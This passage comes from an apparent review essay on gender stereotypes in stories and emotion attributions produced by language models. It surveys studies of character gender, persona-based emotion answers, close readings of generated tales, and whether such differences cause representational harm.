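The gap covers every gendered word in a story, so it doesn't show which character has the trait. In one sample story, written by the smallest model for the trait "gossiping", a girl and her big brother share a secret with their friends. She asks him what gossip is, and he explains and calls it "good gossip". Counting "girl", "brother", "she" and "he" doesn't show who gossips. In a story about aggression, if a boy bullied his sister and she then told their mother, the gendered words could be mostly female even though the aggressor was male. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify, for example, the gender of the aggressor.

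In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models completed personality questionnaires and asked each model to imagine the person behind the answers. They then changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. The share of women rose from 88 to 98 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 22 to 30 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B. With GPT-4o it rose only from 26 to 30 per cent, while the share of non-binary people rose from 29 to 40 per cent. The change made little difference to the other two models, as GPT-3.5 chose mostly women and a small Llama model chose only men in both cases.

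Women tend to score higher on neuroticism in surveys, so these shifts have some basis in fact. When the researchers maximised psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, 89 per cent of the people GPT-4o created and 97 per cent of Claude's were non-binary. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being non-binary, and they worry that the models are treating a minority as disordered. With Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the share of men rose from 78 to 94 per cent.

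Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave three OpenAI models sentences in the style of a schoolchild and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. For "The teacher said I should be more caring", all three models made the writer a girl every time. When "tough" replaced "caring", GPT-3.5 still always chose a girl, GPT-4 gave mixed answers and GPT-4o mostly chose a boy. The "caring" sentence describes a child who isn't caring enough, so the models may be reproducing the expectation that girls should be caring rather than the belief that they are.

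However, prompts that mention gender can change which gender a model chooses. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that six open models favoured "they" more and "he" less when the prompt's wording resembled a test of gender bias. Fulgu and Capraro's prompt asked for a gender outright, so the story prompts, which didn't, are better evidence of what a model writes for an ordinary user.

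### Talking animals

Finkley and colleagues also left out the trait. They gave each model an opening in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and asked it to continue for up to three sentences. They collected 23,800 stories using seven animals and six models, and recorded the pronouns for the animal. The human answers come from readers of a data-journalism site who completed only the river version.

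| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
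| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The two river rows give the fairest comparison because people and models were given nearly the same opening. The models made the animal male somewhat less often than people did, but female only about a fifth as often. People wrote three male animals for every female one, while the models wrote eleven. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have encouraged neutral wording to guard against bias. If so, neutral wording has replaced a much larger share of the female animals than of the male ones.

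The kind of animal strongly affected which gender the models chose, much as a trait does. Cats, which people often think of as feminine, made up just over half of the 513 female animals. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears and 19 of the 3,400 dogs were female. All nine of Mistral's female animals were cats.

The same model can favour male characters in some stories and female characters in others. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* gave ten models, including GPT-4o, an occupation and asked for the opening of a story. Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 per cent of the characters, whereas the much older GPT-2 XL made 82 per cent of its characters men. GPT-4o makes most workers women, but it uses mostly male words in stories for toddlers and makes animals male about 14 times as often as female.

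When the researchers ranked jobs from the most male to the most female, all ten models' rankings were still closer to people's stereotypes than to the actual workforce. The overall balance between men and women can vary between studies of occupations. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2 per cent in their representation.

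### When the choice of character looks like treatment

If a model picks women mainly for stories about care, it creates the same problem as in the invented camping and wedding stories, where men and women differed only because they got different plots. A model may also treat men and women differently within the same plot, and a researcher can estimate how much of the overall difference comes from the choice of plot and how much from the treatment within it.

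In another invented example, a model writes 200 stories about comforting a friend and 800 about hunting for treasure. The protagonists are mostly women in the first plot and men in the second. The table shows how many protagonists act out of concern for someone else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting a friend | 108 of 120 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hunting for treasure | 16 of 80 (20%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
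| All stories | 124 of 200 (62%) | 144 of 800 (18%) |

The overall difference is 44 percentage points. To find out how much of it comes from treatment, a researcher can give both groups the same mix of plots, with 20 per cent comforting and 80 per cent treasure:

> women: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%
>
> men: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Someone who reads all 1,000 stories sees a 44-point difference between women and men, but most of it comes from which plots the model gives to each. When the plot is the same, the difference falls to 8 points. The model still gives women a caring motive more often than men on a treasure hunt.

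The invented numbers are more extreme than the real ones, since a feminine trait raised GPT-4o's share of female characters only from 28 to 39 per cent. The animal stories come closer to the invented numbers, with cats making up about half of the female animals and only about 4 per cent of the male ones. Comparing heroines with heroes in that collection would therefore largely mean comparing cats with dogs, bears and rabbits.

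Reweighting works only if both genders appear in every kind of story. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. The models usually made most workers in an occupation the same gender. If a model makes every housekeeper a woman, there are no male housekeepers to compare them with.

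Recent models also reuse whole combinations of character and setting. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times without specifying a subject. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent. If most of a model's male characters are solitary lighthouse keepers, their loneliness may come from the setting rather than their gender.

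Specifying the character's gender in the prompt, along with the plot, solves this problem but hides which gender the model would have chosen. A model's choice of gender and its portrayal of each gender don't necessarily improve together, so a complete study needs both prompts that specify gender and prompts that don't. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that women outnumbered men across occupations in generated biographies and personas, but that the models still described women and men differently.

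## The emotions models attribute to men and women in the same situation

*Emotion attribution* is the task of saying what a given person would feel in a given situation. The researcher gives a model an event, such as an argument with a loved one, and asks what a man would feel, then asks the same about a woman. Only the gender changes, as with the matched prompts for bedtime stories, so different events can't explain a difference in the emotions. In a story, by contrast, a man may be furious and a woman hurt only because he lost a prize and she lost a friend.

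Some situations are hard to keep the same when a character's gender changes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), which swaps the genders in posts about personal conflicts, includes a post narrated by a man whose pregnant wife says she is exhausted. If the narrator becomes a woman with a husband, she has to be the one who is pregnant and exhausted. Short descriptions mostly avoid this problem, although "When I was insulted by a man" hardly describes the same experience for men and women.

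### Anger for men and sadness for women

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in early 2024, on five models that newer ones have since replaced. They took 7,586 events that people around the world had described in a survey, and told each model to answer as a man and as a woman. An identity that a prompt tells a model to adopt is called a *persona*. Because wording can affect the answer, they phrased the instruction in three ways, beginning "You are", "Adopt the identity of" and "Take the role of":

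> 7,586 events × 5 models × 2 personas × 3 wordings = 227,580 answers

The models had to name one main emotion. The researchers discarded answers of more than one word and merged variants such as "angry" and "anger", which left 212,936 answers.

| Emotion | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
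| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Hurt | 292 | 2,062 |

These differences match what people believe about men's and women's emotions. The match is weaker for shame, which people associate with women. The models attributed it to men and women about equally often, and four of the five attributed it to men slightly or clearly more often.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model:

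| Model | Anger, man | Anger, woman | Sadness, man | Sadness, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,812 | 2,034 | 769 | 972 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,375 | 877 | 684 | 1,562 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3,270 | 645 | 1,265 | 2,987 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2,618 | 3,425 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1,550 | 1,689 |

The largest Llama model attributed anger to men five times as often as to women, while Mistral's ratio was only 1.2. Excluding that Llama model lowers the overall ratio for anger from about 1.9 to 1.5. GPT-4 attributed anger to men clearly more often than to women, but sadness to women only slightly more often than to men.

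When the models made a man angry about an event, they made a woman angry about it too 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they tended to make her feel sad, afraid, hurt or betrayed. If that percentage counts answers in the same way as the totals, it comes to about 6,980 answers, nearly all of the 7,042 in which women were angry. The models therefore seldom made a woman angry about something that didn't anger a man.

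### Comparing the answers with what people reported

These counts can't show whether the models are stereotyping or have learned something true about men and women. To find out, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked again but had the model choose from the survey's seven emotions, then compared its choices with what the respondents had reported. They tested only Llama 2 13B because they judged that all five models showed the same patterns. But the gaps vary so much that the scores below may not be typical of GPT-4 or Mistral.

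The comparison uses recall and precision. For an emotion such as anger, *recall* is the share of events involving anger that the model labels "anger", and *precision* is the share of the model's "anger" answers that are correct. A model that always answered "anger" would have perfect recall for anger but very low precision.

For men's anger, recall was 0.93 and precision was 0.51. For women's, they were 0.49 and 0.81. The two measures together show how often the model says "anger" for every 100 events that made someone angry:

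> men: 93 correct answers; 93 / 0.51 = 182 "anger" answers in total, so 89 are wrong
>
> women: 49 correct answers; 49 / 0.81 = 60 "anger" answers in total, so 11 are wrong

The model thus identified nearly all of the men's anger, but it also attributed anger to men for many events that had caused another emotion. It missed half of the women's anger. For sadness, almost all of the error was in the answers about women. The same calculation gives 213 "sadness" answers for every 100 events that saddened women, and 104 for every 100 that saddened men. For joy, the model did almost equally well for men and women.

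The model was told what had happened, yet it gave the wrong emotion for half of the events that had made women angry. Women may be sad more often in everyday life, which this survey can't measure, but that wouldn't justify these errors. Vague descriptions should cause similar mistakes for men and women, so they don't explain the result.

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a persona's mistakes can resemble those of real people. They had Llama 3.1 405B name the emotion in written scenarios "as a woman" or "as a man". The female persona tended to label anger scenarios as fear, and so did the women among 60 people who took a similar test. This suggests that some of a model's gendered answers could reflect how women interpret a scene. However, only 28 women took part, and they were labelling scenarios written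 by GPT-4o, not reporting their own feelings. Their answers may also reflect stereotypes, as the students' judgements of angry and sad faces did in Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's experiment.

### Whether sadness removes agency

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that the change from anger to sadness matters because it takes agency away from women. They group frustration and disappointment with anger, and fear and hurt with sadness. By their reasoning, a model that attributes anger to a man and sadness to a woman in the same situation portrays only the man as someone who can act.

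The results for pride and hurt fit this argument well. The models attributed pride to men more than twice as often as to women, and hurt to women seven times as often as to men. Disappointment fits badly, because the paper treats it as an agentic emotion but the models attributed it to women more often (6,441 times, against 5,567 for men). Betrayal also fits badly, because people who feel betrayed usually believe that somebody has wronged them, yet it is one of the emotions that the models gave women in place of anger.

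More generally, the name of an emotion doesn't establish whether a character has agency, since a sad person may leave a bad marriage and an angry one may just sulk. In the stories about the science prize, Mark is furious and Maria is hurt, but both stay up all night rebuilding the machine. The argument is right that the emotions usually differ in whether the character feels wronged, but a one-word answer can't show whether she acts on that feeling.

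### The reasons models give

The researchers also asked for short explanations. For the argument with a loved one, Llama 2 7B answered "sadness" as a woman, because the argument might have damaged the relationship, and "anger" as a man, because "my natural instinct would be to defend myself". The woman who had reported this event had felt angry.

Sometimes a model gave both personas the same emotion but gendered reasons for it. One respondent recalled feeling guilty as a child because she thought she had committed a grave sin. Llama 2 7B answered "guilt" for both personas, but the woman felt guilty for not being a perfect daughter, sister or friend, and the man for showing emotions that weren't "manly". When the event was discovering that one has thought only of oneself, GPT-4 answered that both personas would be surprised. It attributed the woman's surprise to the expectation that women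 should be nurturing, and the man's to falling short of values that many people share.

Both of these pairs would score as equal in a count of emotions. The differences within them are similar to the differences in motive that researchers look for in stories.

In a third kind of case, the model gave a disclaimer for only one gender. Asked how a woman would feel when insulted by a man, Llama 2 13B first stated that it was a machine without emotions, then answered "hurt". Answering as a man, it gave "anger" without the disclaimer.

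These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often each kind occurred. A model's explanation may also be a poor guide to why it chose an answer. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models changed their decisions when only the genders of the roles changed, yet they described the choice as gender-neutral in most of the sampled explanations. Gendered explanations show that a model can draw on a stereotype, but gender may still affect an answer that the model explains in neutral terms.

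### Later studies with personas

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, used the same survey to test four other small models, including GPT-4o mini, with personas that combined a gender and a nationality. The models again attributed more anger to men and more sadness and fear to women. They also attributed more shame to men, contrary to the human stereotype, and about the same amount of joy to both genders.

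The paper also reports how accurate the answers were for respondents from 16 countries. Adding "male" to the persona raised accuracy on anger, and adding "female" raised it on sadness and fear. These gains don't show that the stereotypes are partly true, because accuracy on a single emotion is much the same as recall, which goes up whenever a model says "anger" more often, rightly or wrongly. The numbers are also strangely uniform. Accuracy on men's anger rises by exactly 0.05 in 15 of the 16 countries, and accuracy on women's anger falls by exactly 0.01 in 14 of them. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

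The pattern is less clear when models play a romantic partner. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, told Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They presented abusive or controlling situations, such as a partner getting upset because dinner wasn't ready, and asked for an emotion. Overall, they found no significant evidence that personas made the answers more stereotyped. In abusive situations, models with female personas chose stereotypically feminine emotions less often than the same models without a persona.

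The exception was anger, which the male personas of Llama 3 70B chose more often than the female and gender-neutral ones in abusive situations. The female and gender-neutral personas more often chose distress. When the model could answer with any word, the husband persona was most often angry, but the boyfriend persona was more often hurt, so gender alone doesn't determine the answer. The main experiment's list of emotions didn't include sadness, so it couldn't test whether the model attributes sadness more often to women.

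In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini play 734 characters from 160 American films, using summaries of what each character says and does in the script. The model answered three questions from the World Values Survey as each character, such as whether men make better political leaders. Female characters disagreed with such claims more strongly than male characters did, and the gap was wider than among real Americans surveyed in the same decades.

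Chi and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the characters' behaviour, because the prompt didn't tell the model to answer as a man or a woman. But the prompt included the character's name, which usually reveals gender. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the scripts from that of the model's existing assumptions. Because the study measures attitudes rather than feelings, it supports only the general point that a model's versions of fictional people can differ more by gender than real people do.

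In the most recent test, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, October 2026) told four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be people of different ages, races and genders. Each persona rated its reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, such as calm to angry and fearless to fearful. The researchers put the options in every possible order and kept only the answers that stayed mostly the same. The models usually gave female personas more negative reactions than male ones. The racial pattern was even more consistent. Black personas received more negative reactions than White ones in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons.

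This shows that models from 2026 still attribute different emotions to men and women. It doesn't repeat the finding about anger and sadness, because the overall result combines anger with fear, confusion and other reactions, and there was no scale for sadness. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment on the largest models of 2026.

### Whether the prompt invites the stereotype

In one of their three instructions, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told the model to answer while "staying in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". If the identity is just "a woman", it is hard to see how a model could comply without generalizing about women. An actor given the same direction might well resort to a cliché. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that a demographic label may steer a model towards writing *about* gender, such as a blog post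 on the subject, as well as writing *by* people of that gender.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how much a prompt's wording matters. They had five open models write self-descriptions for people of different races and genders, then counted the words that set each group apart. Prompts that implied gender through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", produced fewer of these words than prompts with explicit labels such as "a Hispanic woman". Presenting the identity as answers in an interview also reduced their number. Changing "You are" to "Think of" did not significantly change the disparities between groups.

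*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found few gender differences in a test that did not use personas. The study gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and asked which of 26 emotions each person felt, then repeated the question with the person's gender swapped. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. The other three models each showed a difference for one or two emotions, such as pleasure or anticipation, and no model showed one for anger or sadness.

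Herbert and colleagues conclude that gender bias is present in the three models that differed, but even this may be too strong. Only four of their 155 tests were significant, and about eight should be by chance alone. But they compared only the totals for men and women, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Their descriptions of photographs are also probably calmer than the survey's stories of quarrels and insults, so anger is less likely to appear in them.

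The two studies used different models and events as well as different prompts, so comparing them can't prove that personas caused the stereotype. Persona prompts don't make the stereotype inevitable either, since Mistral received the same instructions as Llama 2 70B and had a far smaller gap. The persona results are best understood as showing which stereotypes a model can produce when gender is the main information in the prompt about a person.

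### From one-word answers to stories

Persona results may not apply to characters described as "she", for two reasons. First, a person asking for a story rarely tells the model to answer as a woman. The model writes about a character who also has a name, a job and a history, any of which may affect her feelings more than her gender does. Second, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites earlier work in which models judged other people's emotions more accurately than they gave first-person reports.

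The way Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues collected answers can also exaggerate a small preference. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always gave its likeliest answer. Here is an invented example for one event:

| | Probability of anger | Probability of sadness | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a man | 45% | 40% | anger |
| As a woman | 40% | 45% | sadness |

The answers look completely different, although the probabilities differ by only five percentage points. At a temperature of 1, the model would make the man angry in about 45 of 100 stories and the woman angry in about 40. The real probabilities may be much further apart, but the published counts can't show how far.

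The feelings inferred from generated stories don't closely match the persona answers either. Women in GPT-2's and GPT-3.5's stories were no less happy than men, so neither set suggests that women are especially sad. However, the persona answers came from different models, and valence and arousal scores could easily miss a change from anger to sadness.

A direct test would combine the two methods. A researcher could write two versions of a story opening that describe the same event and differ only in whether the protagonist is "he" or "she", collect many continuations of each at an ordinary sampling temperature, and have readers name the protagonist's main emotion. None of the studies described here has done this, so it is uncertain whether a model that answers "sadness" for a woman would also write her as sad in a story.

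## What human readers find in the stories

Here are two invented endings to the same adventure:

> Nora fought the pirates bravely until Tom came and saved her.

> Tom fought the pirates bravely until Nora came and saved him.

If two stories contain the same number of words about courage but differ in who does the rescuing, a program that counts those words won't detect the difference, but a reader will. Literary scholars call slow, detailed interpretation of a text *close reading*. *Stereotipi di genere impliciti nelle narrazioni degli LLM* (Raffini, 2025) lists who saves whom and who drives the action among the things that computation can miss.

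Software that extracts who did what to whom, like that used to study fairy tales, would probably detect Tom's rescue. It would have more trouble identifying whose feelings a plot serves. In a story a crowdworker wrote for Beguš, David has lost Amy in a fire and tries living with an artificial copy of her. He buys the copy the same clothes Amy used to wear. The copy puts up with them but hates the constant reminder that she is less real than other people. Counting words would turn up words for patience and kindness, but a reader sees that David is using her to treat his grief and that she objects.

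A reader can also consider what a character must give up to pursue a goal. For example, two characters may both want to start a company, but only one may have to leave a sick parent to do it.

### A cast of folktale roles

For *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (2025), Raffini, Macori and colleagues read 15 stories, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They based the prompt on two classic theories of narrative to make the stories comparable without dictating their plots.

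The first is Vladimir Propp's study of Russian folktales, which sorts characters by what they do in the plot. For example, the villain causes harm and the dispatcher sends the hero on the quest. Propp's hero is a man who desires a princess. Raffini and colleagues cut Propp's seven roles to five and renamed the hero and the princess the "main character" and the "desired character", so that either could have any gender.

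The second is Gustav Freytag's pyramid, which divides a plot into five stages. The exposition introduces the situation, the rise complicates it, the climax is the point of greatest suspense, and the fall leads towards a resolution. The last stage, the "catastrophe", settles the hero's fate, happily or not. The prompt specified about 500 words, with all five roles, all five stages and a physical and psychological description of each character. It left the setting and tone open and didn't mention gender.

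| Role | Male | Female | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Villain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Helper | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Desired character | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Dispatcher | 62% | 38% | 0% |

All 15 villains were men. If villains were equally likely to be men or women, a sample of 15 would be all male only about once in 33,000 times, so even this small sample shows a strong tendency towards male villains. The split among helpers could easily be due to chance.

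The women were resilient, empathetic, wise and gentle in every role. The men varied more, from cruel and ambitious to gentle and altruistic, but much of that variety came from the villains. Comparing all the men with all the women therefore partly means comparing villains with everyone else. The male helpers and desired characters were often altruistic, gentle and intelligent, much like the women. Casting men as villains is still a gender difference, and it fits Masoudian and colleagues' finding that models associate men more with masculine faults than with masculine virtues.

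Heroines climbed ridges, escaped threats, confronted villains and made morally difficult decisions, while heroes repaired things, fought and saved people. Raffini and colleagues interpret the heroines' actions as endurance and the heroes' as physical intervention. However, all four heroes came from ChatGPT, and ten of the eleven heroines came from Gemini and Claude. The contrast may therefore be between ChatGPT and the other two models rather than between genders, especially since Claude mostly wrote crime stories.

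The comparison is fairer among the desired characters, because seven were men and seven were women. The women were mostly companions, captives or sources of inspiration. The men more often protected or guided the main character, though some were also passive.

### Who rescues whom

Close reading adds the most when readers examine the relationships between characters. All five of Gemini's main characters were women named Elara. In one story she flees the villain, and the man she desires saves her. In another, a mysterious messenger stops the final confrontation. In a third, she is an aspiring artist who draws her courage from a successful male artist. Counting words with a dictionary could easily identify Elara as brave and capable in each of these stories without showing how much she depends on someone else.

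Claude's heroines protect a lighthouse, a library or documents that would expose the villain. The experts who help them are often women, such as a naval historian and a police inspector, but a man usually steps in when the conflict becomes physical. In ChatGPT's stories, one hero rescues his sister and another a woman he loves. One rescued woman tells her rescuer, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." Software that recorded only the rescue would miss this objection.

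In another Gemini story, a female ship's captain tries to save a man and fails, and the villain kills everyone. Raffini and colleagues read this as suggesting that nobody can overturn the bias. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a "catastrophe" and the model took the word in its everyday sense.

These readers count both a man who saves a woman and a woman who fails to save a man as evidence of bias, which also makes it hard to say what an unbiased story would look like. They regard the resilient, intelligent heroine as a new stereotype because she appears so often in the models' stories. They allow some exceptions, such as the story in which Elara longs for another woman.

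Only one story has an object as its desired "character". The paper's table attributes that story to Gemini, but the text attributes it to ChatGPT. Small mistakes like this matter because there are so few stories that misclassifying one changes a percentage by almost seven points.

### Mothers and fathers hearing the same news

In an article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, McKenna and Tshuma describe a pattern they found across 112 prompts. Their longer paper shows that only 96 of these produced stories:

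> 12 names × 2 openings × 4 models = 96 stories
>
> 4 questions about economic development × 4 models = 16 answers

The article mainly contrasts Schalk's plans with Nompilo's feelings. It presents both characters as having just collected their school-leaving certificates, but Nompilo's story, with its rooster and clanking security gate, seems to begin with her getting out of bed. The article also lists Melukuthula and Nomfundo as the characters with missing fathers, whereas the paper lists Melukuthula and Mthokozisi.

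A less prominent finding from McKenna and Tshuma is more convincing. They report that in nearly all the stories, the fathers are restrained and the mothers are expressive. A father in the shed, smelling of engine oil, greets his child's success with "the slight upturn of the mouth that passed for a smile". A mother cries, hugs the child and says aloud what the moment means. When both parents are present, they hear the same news about the same child, so the plot can't explain why they react differently.

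This is close to a matched experiment within a single story. Most automatic studies would miss it because they measure only the protagonist or combine the words for all the characters. It also fits the results for GPT-4o, which tended to write male characters when the prompt asked for an emotionally suppressed character. The evidence is limited because it is reported as "nearly all" rather than as a count.

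One of the names was Sioux McKenna's own. ChatGPT placed this character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, preoccupied by dreams of a mysterious man and a message about a secret meeting. When McKenna entered the same opening while logged in to her own account, the character became a South African education researcher thinking about a seminar. The motive changed from romance to work once the model had some facts about her. This is only one pair of stories, but stories written from a name alone may exaggerate how stereotyped characters are for users who supply more detail.

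### Less traditional roles, more beautiful women

In half of the prompts in Beguš's experiment, the creator of an artificial human fell in love with it, and in the other half someone else did. When the lover was someone else, only 2 of GPT-4's 20 stories followed the traditional pattern of a male creator, a female creation and a male lover. Ten of GPT-4's 40 stories (25 per cent) included a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3 per cent of the stories people wrote. Spillner, in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, likewise found that ChatGPT gave women some jobs that people associate with men.

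The descriptions were more conventional. Beguš counted the qualities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the artificial humans:

| Quality | Artificial men | Artificial women |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional intelligence | 21 | 21 |
| Beauty | 3 | 19 |
| Grace | 2 | 8 |
| Kindness | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional depth or ability | 7 | 3 |

The equal counts for intelligence are misleading because there were more artificial women than men. GPT-4 alone created 24 women, while the two models together created about 20 men. Relative to their numbers, the men received more praise for their intelligence and less for their looks. The result for emotion goes against the stereotype, perhaps because these plots are often about whether an artificial person can feel anything.

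The crowdworkers gave their characters more traditional roles than GPT-4 did, but they described artificial men and women in much the same way. Beguš found no real difference in the vocabulary apart from "beautiful" and "handsome". Both sexes did housework, and the writers sexualised both. GPT-4 would therefore appear less stereotyped than the crowdworkers in a study that recorded only who plays which role, but it might well appear more stereotyped in one that recorded only descriptions.

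Beguš found little difference in motive between the male and female creators in the models' stories, mainly because these characters had so little motive at all. Nearly all of them were brilliant, hard-working and obsessed with their invention. In a University of California article, Pohl quotes Beguš describing the characters as "flat, generic and unmotivated". As with the smallest models' children's stories, an absence of gender differences can be a sign of thin writing. The crowdworkers' stories more often gave a reason for wanting an artificial companion. Loneliness was a theme in 25 of them and grief in 11.

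These stories date from March 2023. When Beguš repeated the exercise in May 2024, GPT-4 wrote more dialogue and more detailed characters, but most of the earlier patterns remained. Fifty stories by Llama 3 70B were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

### The heroine who leaves the city

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. In the typical American version of the dominant plot, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city, organises an event that revives the community, and decides to stay. The city represents self-centred ambition, so pursuing her communal goal means giving up the career she had there.

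The stories about women are not enough to show that the model punishes women for ambition, because men, children and grandmothers sometimes have the same adventure, and Rettberg and Wigers did not compare male and female protagonists. The communal motive may be part of the plot whatever the protagonist's gender. Similarly, Jean's goal of giving free workshops on managing money is evidence of a gender difference only if men in similar stories have such goals less often.

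Rettberg did most of the reading and found that the same material kept recurring after the first ten stories from each country. Stopping there is reasonable for identifying a typical plot, but it takes more stories to show whether that plot is more common for women than for men.

### What readers bring with them

In *Reflections of ChatGPT on Gender Discourse*, Sarıkaya and Yılmaz first asked ChatGPT directly how men and women divide their work. It gave gender-neutral answers, so they asked for ten short stories about families and couples instead. Some of the differences they found are obvious. Ella manages her elderly parents' medicine, meals and doctors' visits, while her brother Liam does repairs and plays board games with them. After Emily and Jake argue, she wipes away tears and he tries to calm his racing thoughts.

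Other interpretations go well beyond the text. In a story about watching television, John likes the end of the sofa nearest his snacks, and Emily curls up under a blanket at the other end. Sarıkaya and Yılmaz conclude that John controls where the two characters sit. Nothing in the sentence supports this, and they probably would not have drawn the same conclusion about Emily if she had sat beside the snacks.

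Swapping the names and giving the story to a second reader would test that suspicion, but Sarıkaya and Yılmaz don't report doing so. They, Raffini and colleagues, and McKenna and Tshuma also don't report how often independent readers agreed. Readers can agree, as the three judges of matched bedtime stories mostly did, but those judges were answering narrow questions about pairs of stories. Hiding a character's gender would also help, because people in Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's experiment judged the same kinds of facial expression differently on men and women.

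Readers may also find what they were looking for. McKenna and Tshuma's framework for reading the stories already had them looking at who receives plans and institutional futures and who receives feelings and relationships, and they reported almost exactly that division. They acknowledge that being two women academics in South Africa, one white and one Black, affects what they notice.

*Clustering discourses* partly solves the problem of small samples by using software to group 2,100 Portuguese stories about Black and white women by similarity, after which the researchers read a selection closely. Grouping the stories first makes it harder to build an argument on a few striking examples. The study included no stories about men, but the method would work just as well for comparing heroes with heroines.

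### Where readers and software disagree

The findings of human readers and software match most closely on appearance. Raffini and colleagues repeatedly found women who were graceful, pale and slim, although less often in Gemini's stories. Beguš's counts for beauty show a similar pattern, as do the automatic results for several other models.

Human readers and software agree least about agency. The software scored women in GPT-3.5's stories slightly lower on power than men, whereas Raffini and colleagues found heroines who crossed dangerous country and made the decisions that moved the plot. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the methods also pick up different parts of a story. If a heroine acts bravely for 450 words and a man rescues her in the last 50, a word count will mostly reflect her bravery, while a reader will probably remember the rescue.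 The gap in agency words can therefore be small even when women and men differ greatly in how often they solve the problem.

Human readers' findings on intelligence are as inconsistent as the automatic scores. Raffini and colleagues found that both women and male helpers were often intelligent, while Beguš found that men were more often intelligent once the number of characters is taken into account.

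The readers' clearest finding about emotion, the contrast between mothers and fathers, has no equivalent in the automated analyses. A researcher could easily check it on a large scale by generating several thousand stories in which a child brings home good exam results, removing the words that identify each parent's gender, and having readers rate each parent's reaction separately.

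## Whether the differences amount to representational harm

A gap between stories for daughters and stories for sons is a fact about text, whereas harm happens to people. The argument that the gap is harmful usually rests on four claims:

1. Language models portray male and female characters differently.
2. The differences follow stereotypes.
3. Many people read the stories.
4. Reading them changes what people believe about men and women, or what they choose to do.

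The experiments with matched prompts leave little doubt that the models' wording changes with gender. Many of the differences also follow stereotypes, most clearly the attention to women's looks and the emphasis on warmth in stories for girls.

There is little evidence about the readership of generated stories. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, whose study of 500,000 texts appears below, cite an analysis in which creative writing was the most common consumer use of ChatGPT, at 21 per cent of conversations. That presumably includes poems and scripts too. Finkley and colleagues mention that parents read their children stories from Google's Gemini Storybook, which produces ten-page illustrated books on request. Neither source shows how many generated stories a typical reader sees, which matters a great deal if each story has only a small effect.

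The claim about readers' beliefs has the least support. None of the studies described here has measured whether stories by language models change what people think men and women want or feel.

### Harm with and without an effect on readers

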